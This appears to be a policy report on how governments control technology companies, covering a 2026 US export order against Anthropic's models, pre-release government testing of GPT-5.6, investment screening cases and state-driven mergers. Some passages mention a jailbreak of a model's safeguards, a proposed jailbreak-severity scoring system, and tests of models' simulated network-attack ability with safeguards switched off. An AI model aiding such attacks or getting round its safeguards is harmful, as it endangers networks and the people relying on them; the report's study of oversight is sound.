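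The order was also much broader than the rule behind it. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including Britons and Canadians. Section 4817 requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as one to control. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed these steps. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

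Anthropic did not sue. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed the department's goodwill for its next release as well as this one. One of its customers sued instead. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, was building Fable into its product and employed developers in Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds the broader claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again, as Spencer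 Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. (Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented Legion.)

No judge ruled on the export order, and the Commerce Department is free to send the same kind of letter again. Timing favours the government, because an order like this can be nearly over before a court suspends it. In the supply chain dispute, Anthropic won its first suspension 17 days after filing suit, which is quick for a court. The export order lasted 18 days in total.

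### Asking instead of ordering

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models at the end of June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to release them first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

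OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

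Both sides describe the delay as voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the July launch, quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. If that is accurate, the request looks much like direction in the sense of the Hynix ruling, since Altman had just seen Lutnick shut down Anthropic's best product. Still, OpenAI had been showing officials the model since before that shutdown, so it would probably have accepted some delay anyway. It delayed for two weeks when asked, but nobody knows whether a request would have been enough for a six-month delay.

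OpenAI said it was accepting these terms while the government worked out a repeatable process. The agencies completed a framework for this process by the August deadline, and White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. The government decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September.

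From the details made public so far, the testing scheme appears to give officials no authority to delay or prevent a release, as CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* notes. The scheme covers closed models with state-of-the-art capability and national security risks, but not open models, according to Axios' August report *Scoop* (2026), which also found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". If a test goes badly and the developer still wants to launch, officials can use only persuasion and the export letter, as in June.

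### The export letter as a safety tool

The letter's main advantage is speed. Lutnick did not need a new law, a hearing or Anthropic's agreement, and a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable within hours. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, a government would want to act this quickly. The order also got results that a request might not have, including a repaired safeguard and a list of commitments about future models.

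But the letter worked as a recall partly by accident. Export law covers access by foreigners, so Anthropic was still free to serve Americans. It stopped only because it couldn't tell them apart from its other customers. A developer that checked passports at sign-up could have kept serving Americans, and an American criminal could have kept using the model. In future, the same kind of letter might block access only for foreigners.

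For the same reason, the order hit many people who posed no threat. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Some of them used the models for defence. Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, but the letter also cut off access to Mythos for vetted partners who were using it to repair software. The ban on foreign employees affected Anthropic's own research teams. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought it would push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home.

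A safety rule works mainly by letting companies know in advance what they must not do, and secrecy prevented that. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, other developers could not learn from the letter how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, or how to avoid receiving a letter themselves. Anthropic responded by starting to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would rate how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, and how easy it is to find and use. Commerce could do something similar within existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical thresholds that concern it in a holding category already in the export rules, where every developer could see them.

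It is unclear why only Anthropic received a letter. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, and several of Trump's advisers had publicly attacked it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal vendetta or extreme hawkishness. A vendetta seemed less likely two weeks later, when OpenAI faced restrictions too. Still, officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution but held a conversation with OpenAI. This may be partly because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, which left officials less time to talk to Anthropic.

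Anthropic's critics had a simpler explanation. The company had spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that "they wrote the legal predicate themselves". The criticism has some merit. But if the developer most open about its model's dangers is the most likely to lose the model, other developers will learn not to disclose such dangers.

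Even a lawful and well-aimed letter would only delay the spread of a model's abilities, because the government cannot recall weights that someone has already published. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. The testers simulated an attack on a company network that took 32 steps to finish. The leading American models got through an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 managed only 17. It completed the attack once in ten tries, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The American models are still ahead, but the gap is narrowing, so when Washington holds one back, it delays the spread of that ability only until open-weight developers catch up.

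## How do governments block or undo the sale of technology companies?

Through investment screening, governments review takeovers and investments on security grounds and can block or undo them. Governments use it far more often than the powers the United States tried on Anthropic in 2026, and courts have had more chances to define its limits. The American version is in the Defense Production Act, the statute Hegseth threatened to invoke. Section 721 of the act lets the president stop a foreign buyer from taking control of an American business.

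### From notice to forced sale

An American review normally begins when the buyer and seller notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. Filing is required only for some deals, mainly those that involve sensitive technology or a foreign government's money. Many companies file anyway because clearance largely protects a deal from later challenge. CFIUS can review an unreported deal years after it closes.

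CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and can take another 45 to investigate it. During that time it can forbid the parties to close the deal. If officials find a risk, they usually look for conditions that would remove it. The companies might agree to keep customer data in the United States, bar foreign staff from certain systems or accept a government-approved director. Trump's golden share in U.S. Steel was an unusually strong condition of this kind. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks its agreement. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, a phone company under German control, for breaking a 2018 agreement by failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

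If no conditions would be sufficient, the president has 15 days to decide what to do. The president can prohibit a deal that has not closed or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought. Presidents have issued only about a dozen such orders since Congress created the power in 1988, because companies tend to withdraw once they learn that CFIUS will recommend a prohibition.

The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, including whether a company is really a threat, but they can still review the procedure. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without first notifying CFIUS. The sites lay in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without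 due process. The government should have told Ralls what it was deciding, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Judge Lin later thought the Pentagon owed Anthropic much the same protection. The ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back, and the two sides settled in 2015.

Presidents can also define the threat very broadly. Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, offered about $117 billion for Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips. Qualcomm's directors refused, so Broadcom asked the shareholders to replace them. Qualcomm took the matter to CFIUS, which ordered it in March 2018 to postpone the shareholder vote, two days before it was due. The Treasury mainly objected because it expected Broadcom to cut research spending, which would weaken Qualcomm and help Chinese companies dominate the next generation of mobile networks. Shareholders might reasonably have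 disagreed with its forecast of research spending. Trump prohibited the takeover on 12 March, before the two companies had agreed to any deal, and disqualified all of Broadcom's candidates for the board.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI. Such a deal is void if it closes without approval. Ministers can call in other deals for review for up to five years after they close. In November 2022, ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 percent of a factory in Wales. Nexperia sold the plant to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million.

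China's current rules date from 2021. According to Withers, a law firm, officials have 15 business days to decide whether a deal needs a review, then 30 for a general review or 60 for a deeper one, which they can extend. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) adds that the parties may not close before clearance. The rules set no specific penalty for failing to file, and the harshest sanction was an order to undo the deal. Until officials used that sanction on Meta, most foreign investors and their advisers therefore saw little to gain from filing.

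### TikTok

ByteDance, a Chinese internet company, bought the American-focused video app Musical.ly in 2017 for about $1 billion and later merged it into TikTok. ByteDance did not notify CFIUS of the purchase, and CFIUS opened a review two years later. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The company sued, and the Biden administration put the case on hold while it tried to negotiate conditions.

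In a draft agreement, ByteDance offered to store American users' data with the US cloud company Oracle, let Oracle inspect TikTok's source code and give the US government power to shut the service down. Officials rejected the offer, partly because they doubted that anyone could check compliance. They told a court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected the review to take three years.

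In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which named ByteDance and gave it until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok would face heavy fines. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that the law was justified by the government's concern about China collecting data on some 170 million American users, which was unrelated to what people said on the app. A foreign-owned AI developer would probably struggle to argue that its case was different, since people tell chatbots at least as much about themselves as they reveal on TikTok.

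TikTok shut down its service for a few hours that weekend. Trump, who had changed his mind about the app, then told officials not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the delay. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX each took 15 percent of a new joint venture. Investors connected to ByteDance's existing shareholders took much of the rest, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law would have treated the venture as foreign-controlled.

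ByteDance also still owns the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos each user sees. It could hardly have sold the algorithm, because China had put such technology under export control in 2020 and could have vetoed a sale. The joint venture has a licence to use the algorithm, retrains it on American users' data and runs it on Oracle's servers. The 2024 law rules out any "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" after a sale, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, questioned whether a licence is compatible with that. But under the law the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved this one in September 2025.

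### Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding by itself. It runs on other companies' models, so its maker, Butterfly Effect, is not strictly an AI developer. Butterfly Effect started in Beijing and launched Manus in March 2025. Four months later it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) explains that the move avoided both American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

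Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop operating in China. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment.

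In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it. The one-sentence notice gave no reasons and, as Quartz points out, did not name Meta. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls it the first publicly confirmed case of China using its investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Many lawyers had expected China to use export controls instead, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*.

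China's claim to authority over the deal was debatable, because an American company had bought a Singaporean one and the Chinese rules cover foreign investment in China. The NDRC avoided this problem by prohibiting the acquisition of the Manus "project" (Chambers uses the same word in its account of the decision) without saying which shares or assets it meant. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* suggests that the NDRC kept the notice short to leave nothing to contest in arbitration. That is a guess about motives, but the notice's brevity certainly had that effect. Meta maintained that it had broken no law but complied anyway. China had other ways to put pressure on it, since the founders were stuck in Beijing and Chinese advertisers supply roughly a tenth of Meta's revenue.

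The deal was hard to undo because it had closed four months earlier. Meta had paid, Manus's staff were working in Meta's Singapore office, and the previous investors had taken their money out. China reportedly gave the companies several weeks to undo the deal and wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

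Manus's earlier investors bought the company back from Meta. A person close to Manus told Caixin that the buyers included Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, and that they paid $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Manus also had to delete some users' data from the months under Meta, and attributed this to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions" (*A Note to Our Users*, 2026). Users could back the data up first and restore it two days later. On 1 September Manus became independent again under its founders.

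Meta seems to have recovered roughly what it paid, but it missed the company's later rise in value. On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). Excluding the new money, the company was valued at almost $3.5 billion, about 70 percent more than the buyers had paid Meta a few weeks earlier. By then China had let both founders travel again.

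China got the deal reversed, but this didn't restore the position of December 2025. A source close to the transaction told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates the shareholding, whereas the American firm Benchmark had led a funding round in 2025. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. The order also could not remove whatever Meta's engineers had learned from working beside the Manus team for eight months, and nobody outside Meta knows how much that was.

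China has since intervened in a deal with even weaker ties to the country. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) mentions that China blocked Japan's SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion, because the purchase included operations in China. The two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the sale.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the billion. The Chinese company Wingtech took control of it in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general investment screening law, so Dutch ministers needed a different legal power when they became worried about Nexperia in 2025.

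On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a company owned by Wingtech. No minister had used the act, a 1952 law for securing supplies in an emergency, before. It let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year, such as moving equipment, technology or staff abroad. Karremans cited serious failings in how Nexperia was run by its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. The United States had also put pressure on the Dutch. It had just extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to companies that Wingtech owned, and court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

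Separately, Nexperia's senior managers complained to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that deals with disputes inside companies, that Zhang was making Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another of his companies. On 1 October the court suspended him. Six days later it appointed an independent director with a decisive vote and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer direct it.

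On 4 October China's commerce ministry retaliated by banning exports of the chips Nexperia finished in China. The company was vulnerable to the ban because it made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its European output to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan, for cutting and packaging. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. Nexperia then stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan because managers there no longer obeyed head office.

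China began to allow some exports again after Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and on 19 November Karremans suspended the order. Wingtech still did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures rested on company law and stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management.

Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese businesses have separated further since then. The Chinese business said in August that it had begun mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after losing its European ones, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and the Dutch company's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia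 in turn is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others for building a rival supply chain.

On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech replied that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court's appointees are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the appointees deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says they proposed doing so. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, thinks Nexperia could still reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*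 (2026).

Both owners and managers have suffered large losses. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $389 million, about a quarter below its quarterly average for 2025, though they are growing again. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70 percent of their value between January and mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Dutch state achieved its main aim of keeping the headquarters and European factories out of Zhang's control. But it never had any power over the plant in Dongguan, and it seems to have underestimated how much Nexperia depended on that plant.

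### What screening can do about AI developers

Screening gives governments strong control over who may own an AI developer. Since 2018 CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment, has also been able to review small stakes in American companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. In 2023 it reportedly forced a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, an American start-up that designs AI chips.

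CFIUS's conditions could be as useful as its vetoes. Suppose a Gulf state's fund wants 10 percent of a leading developer and a seat on the board. CFIUS could approve the investment on condition that the fund's director stays out of technical discussions, that nobody from the fund can access the model weights, that the weights stay in American data centres and that an outside auditor checks compliance every year. While the agreement lasted, a serious breach could lead to a fine or a forced sale. Auditors would have an easier job than Oracle had with TikTok, because recording who opens a file of weights is simpler than understanding two billion lines of code. It would be much harder to check whether a foreign owner had secretly influenced how a model behaves.

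CFIUS has a weaker legal basis for controlling the developer's own conduct. The law ties its conditions to risks that arise from the deal, and a rule that every model must wait two months for government testing has little to do with a Gulf fund's 10 percent stake. The U.S. Steel agreement suggests that a determined president can get more than the law strictly supports when both companies badly want approval. But a developer with other investors could drop the fund and avoid the condition.

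Screening gives officials almost no power when no deal is pending. CFIUS has no general authority over a developer whose owners and funding are American, even if its next model is dangerous. Screening also misses much of what makes an AI company valuable, because a foreign rival can hire away its researchers without buying any shares. China has responded by restricting travel. Earlier in 2026 it began limiting foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies, and in September it extended the limits to some of their spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

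## What happened when governments made technology companies merge?

Governments can sometimes bring about mergers as well as block them. In 1999 South Korea pushed two unwilling chipmakers into merging. In the 1960s and 1970s Britain, France and Japan tried to combine their computer makers, mainly to compete with the American company IBM. All four governments relied more on money than on legal orders. In 2026 Canada and Germany encouraged two AI companies to merge but didn't order them to.

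### Hyundai and LG

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 left South Korea's conglomerates with debts they could hardly service. Hyundai Electronics, which made memory chips, owed nearly seven times its equity. Kim Dae-jung, who became president in February 1998, wanted the largest conglomerates to stop building rival factories in the same industries and swap businesses instead, a plan that became known as the Big Deal. In September 1998 the conglomerates announced a programme that included merging the chip businesses of Hyundai and LG.

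Hyundai and LG accepted that one of them would hold 70 percent of the merged business, but each wanted that share. According to the trade news service Tech Monitor, they were still arguing late that year over which foreign consultancy should decide, and the government was threatening punitive measures. They finally hired the American firm Arthur D. Little, which recommended Hyundai in December. LG rejected the recommendation as biased.

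The government had no statute that let it order LG to sell, but it controlled many of the country's large banks, some of which it had taken over during the crisis. Newlands reported that at the end of December these banks refused LG new credit and threatened to call in its existing loans. The whole LG group depended on bank credit, so the threat affected far more than its chip business. On 6 January 1999 LG's chairman, Koo Bon-moo, met the president and agreed to give up the chip company altogether. The president's spokesman described Koo as "tormented" by the decision.

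The government probably offered rewards too. Several sources in Korea told Newlands that the government had promised LG a bigger role in telecommunications, including control of Dacom, a telephone company. At the time, LG could not increase its holding in Dacom because it already ran a mobile network, but it took control of the company about a year later.

Hyundai and LG took until April to agree on a price. LG's shares in the chip company were worth around $1 billion. LG wanted that in cash plus another $3.1 billion, half of what Hyundai expected to gain from the merger over five years. Meanwhile, the case for merging weakened as Hyundai's share of the world market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, rose from 8 percent in 1997 to 12.4 percent in 1998. Tech Monitor (1999) reported that analysts suspected both companies of stalling in the hope that a recovering market would let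 them stay separate. Hyundai eventually paid $2.2 billion, according to Tech Monitor, about half of what LG had first demanded.

The merged company began operating on 14 October 1999 under Hyundai's name. The programme's other big swap, in which Samsung would have traded its car business for Daewoo's electronics business, collapsed. The government's control of the banks was therefore not enough to force through every deal it wanted.

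### From Hynix to SK hynix

At first the merger seemed to be going well. In an anniversary statement, SK hynix (2000), as the company is now called, said its share of the DRAM market was 23.3 percent, up from 21.1 percent for the two separate businesses before the merger. It also said the merger had cut product development times by 6 to 12 months. But SK hynix (1999) had forecast the same saving on the day of the launch, so the company may have repeated its forecast instead of measuring the result.

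The company still owed 8.5 trillion won (about $7.7 billion) when chip prices collapsed in 2001. It lost about 5 trillion won that year, changed its name to Hynix and left the Hyundai group. The state-controlled banks that had forced LG to sell then had to rescue Hynix. The state-owned Korea Development Bank bought most of Hynix's bonds as they fell due. In 2001 and 2002 the creditors exchanged several trillion won of loans for shares and became its majority owners.

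In April 2002 Hynix's creditors approved a preliminary deal to sell its memory business to the American chipmaker Micron for shares worth about $3.4 billion. Hynix's directors unanimously rejected the deal, even though the creditors had kept the company alive. Later that year Micron asked the US government for protection against Hynix.

In 2003 the United States put an anti-subsidy duty of about 44 percent on Hynix's chips, and the European Union imposed one of about 35 percent. Japan added a duty of about 27 percent in 2006. The dispute over these duties led to the World Trade Organization's ruling on what it means to "direct" a private body, which left the American duty in place. Hynix supplied some American customers from a factory in Oregon, whose chips were not subject to the duty. By 2009 all three governments had removed their duties.

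The creditors spent years looking for a buyer, and LG did not want its old business back. In 2012 SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, bought 21 percent for about 3.4 trillion won, and the company became SK hynix. It later led the market in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor in AI systems, and became Nvidia's main supplier. In 2025 it overtook Samsung in DRAM sales and made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won.

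### ICL and the Plan Calcul

In the 1960s, Britain's Labour government worried that IBM would take over the country's computer market. In July 1968 it brought together International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and the computer business of English Electric to form International Computers Limited (ICL), the largest computer maker outside the United States. The government gave ICL £13.5 million for research and paid £3.5 million for 10.5 percent of the shares. English Electric and the electronics company Plessey took 18 percent each, and ICT's shareholders kept the rest.

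In return, the government wanted a new family of British computers that could compete with IBM's. ICL already had two families, ICT's 1900 series and English Electric's System 4, and neither could run programs written for the other. The company had to keep supporting both groups of customers while it designed a third family, the 2900 series, which it did not launch until 1974. The government contributed another £40 million towards that work and favoured ICL when buying large computers.

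ICL grew for much of the 1970s, and the state sold its shares in 1979. By 1981 the company was close to collapse. Margaret Thatcher's government, which generally disliked rescuing companies, guaranteed £200 million of ICL's loans. New managers took over and turned to the Japanese company Fujitsu for chips. Fujitsu bought 80 percent of ICL in 1990 and stopped using the ICL name in 2002.

France had two further grievances against the United States. The American company General Electric had taken over Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and the US government had held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government responded with the Plan Calcul ("computing plan"), under which two small computer makers merged to form the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

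The state signed a contract with CII's owners in April 1967. It promised several hundred million francs over about five years, mostly for research, and encouraged public bodies to buy CII's machines. In return, CII had to develop a range of medium-sized computers under French control. The government initially left the shares with private electrical groups, chiefly Thomson and CGE, which later disagreed about the company's future.

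CII produced a range of computers, called Iris, but still depended heavily on public customers. In 1973 it joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European alliance called Unidata. A new French government abandoned the alliance in 1975 and merged CII into Bull the following year, providing about 1.2 billion francs in subsidies over four years. By then General Electric had sold its share of Bull to Honeywell, another American company, which kept 47 percent of the merged group. France had started the plan ten years earlier because an American company had bought Bull, but the merger left its national champion partly American-owned. The state nationalised the group in 1982, later privatised it, and agreed in 2025 to buy back its supercomputer business.

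### Japan's three pairs

Japan had six makers of large computers in 1971: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki. The United States was pressing Japan to open its market, and IBM had just launched a new family of machines. Officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) thought six companies were too many to survive and wanted them to merge into two or three.

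The companies refused to merge. Most of them made computers in one division of a much larger electrical business with its own banks and partners, and a merger would have meant handing a promising division to a rival. They had also built their machines on technology from different American companies, so their products did not fit together easily.

MITI settled for having the companies work in pairs, and offered to pay about half the cost of developing new computers between 1972 and 1976 if they did. Fujitsu joined Hitachi, NEC joined Toshiba, and Mitsubishi joined Oki. NEC and Toshiba were a fairly natural match because NEC used Honeywell's technology, Toshiba used General Electric's, and Honeywell had bought General Electric's computer business in 1970.

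Cooperation within the pairs was limited. Fujitsu and Hitachi agreed to build machines that could run IBM's programs, but each designed its own models and they kept competing for customers. Some companies still left the business. Oki gave up large computers, and Toshiba left them to NEC in 1978. Fujitsu overtook IBM in computer sales in Japan in 1979. MITI took a similar approach to the joint chip research it began in 1976, in which companies shared a laboratory but kept their own businesses.

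### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

On 24 April 2026, the Canadian AI developer Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced plans to merge. Both sell AI to companies and governments that want control over their own data. According to Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, Cohere had struggled to keep up with richer American developers. Aleph Alpha had scaled back its own language models and mainly helped clients use AI from any developer.

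The Canadian and German governments wanted Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge but did not order it. The two countries had launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) records, and both digital ministers attended the merger announcement in Berlin. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reports that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, so the merger is in effect a takeover. The German press valued the combined company at $20 billion, which would make the Aleph Alpha shareholders' stake worth about $2 billion.

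The largest sum offered in April came from a private company, the German retailer Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl and already held a large stake in Aleph Alpha. It promised €500 million for Cohere's next funding round, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Schwarz also has a commercial interest, because the merged company will offer its products on the group's cloud service. The German government was set to become an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders reassure others, but nobody announced how much it would spend.

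Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulators' approval (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). On 29 October Canada committed to buying up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. It will pay in stages while Cohere reports on its progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, and keep its Canadian headquarters and incorporation. The funding round aimed to raise a total of C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Dina, *'Frontier fatalism'*, 2026), so Canada would own around 4 percent of Cohere if it paid the full amount.

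Germany chose a much cheaper method. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reports that the finance ministry has approved a one-euro stake with extensive special rights. The government is also considering a larger stake. Cohere must protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. These promises could conflict with the Canadian ones if Cohere ever has to cut staff or close a laboratory.

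It is unclear whether the merger has closed. On 3 November, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) referred to Cohere's growth "following its merger with Aleph Alpha", which suggests that the merger had closed. On 26 November, Knauth reported only that the companies had agreed to merge.

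### Did the mergers help?

| Case | Government's lever | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai–LG, 1998–99 | Threat to cut off bank credit | Fewer rival factories and less debt | Merger, near-bankruptcy within two years, market leader by 2025 |
| ICL, 1968 | Grants, a 10.5 percent stake, public orders | A British rival to IBM | Merger, rescue in 1981, sale to Fujitsu in 1990 |
| CII, 1966–76 | Research grants and public orders | Computers under French control | Merger, then absorption into part-American Bull |
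| Japan's six makers, from 1971 | Subsidies for companies that worked in pairs | Two or three large companies | No mergers, limited cooperation, strong domestic makers |
| Cohere–Aleph Alpha, 2026 | Promised orders, then share purchases | An alternative to American and Chinese AI | Agreement signed in September, too early to judge |

It is fairly easy to tell whether a government got the merger it wanted, but much harder to tell whether the merger did any good, because nobody saw how the companies would have fared apart. Assessments can also change over time. The Korean merger looked like a disaster in 2002, but by 2025 the company it created was one of the most profitable chipmakers in the world.

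Hyundai was already growing quickly before it bought LG's business, so its size was not all due to the merger. A year after the merger, its market share was only about two percentage points higher than the two businesses' combined share had been. The purchase also added to Hyundai's debts shortly before the worst slump in the industry's history. But each generation of memory factories costs more than the last, and most of the world's DRAM makers have since disappeared. Hyundai and LG might both have failed in 2001 without each other's factories and engineers. SK hynix still makes chips in Cheongju, where LG had its main plant.

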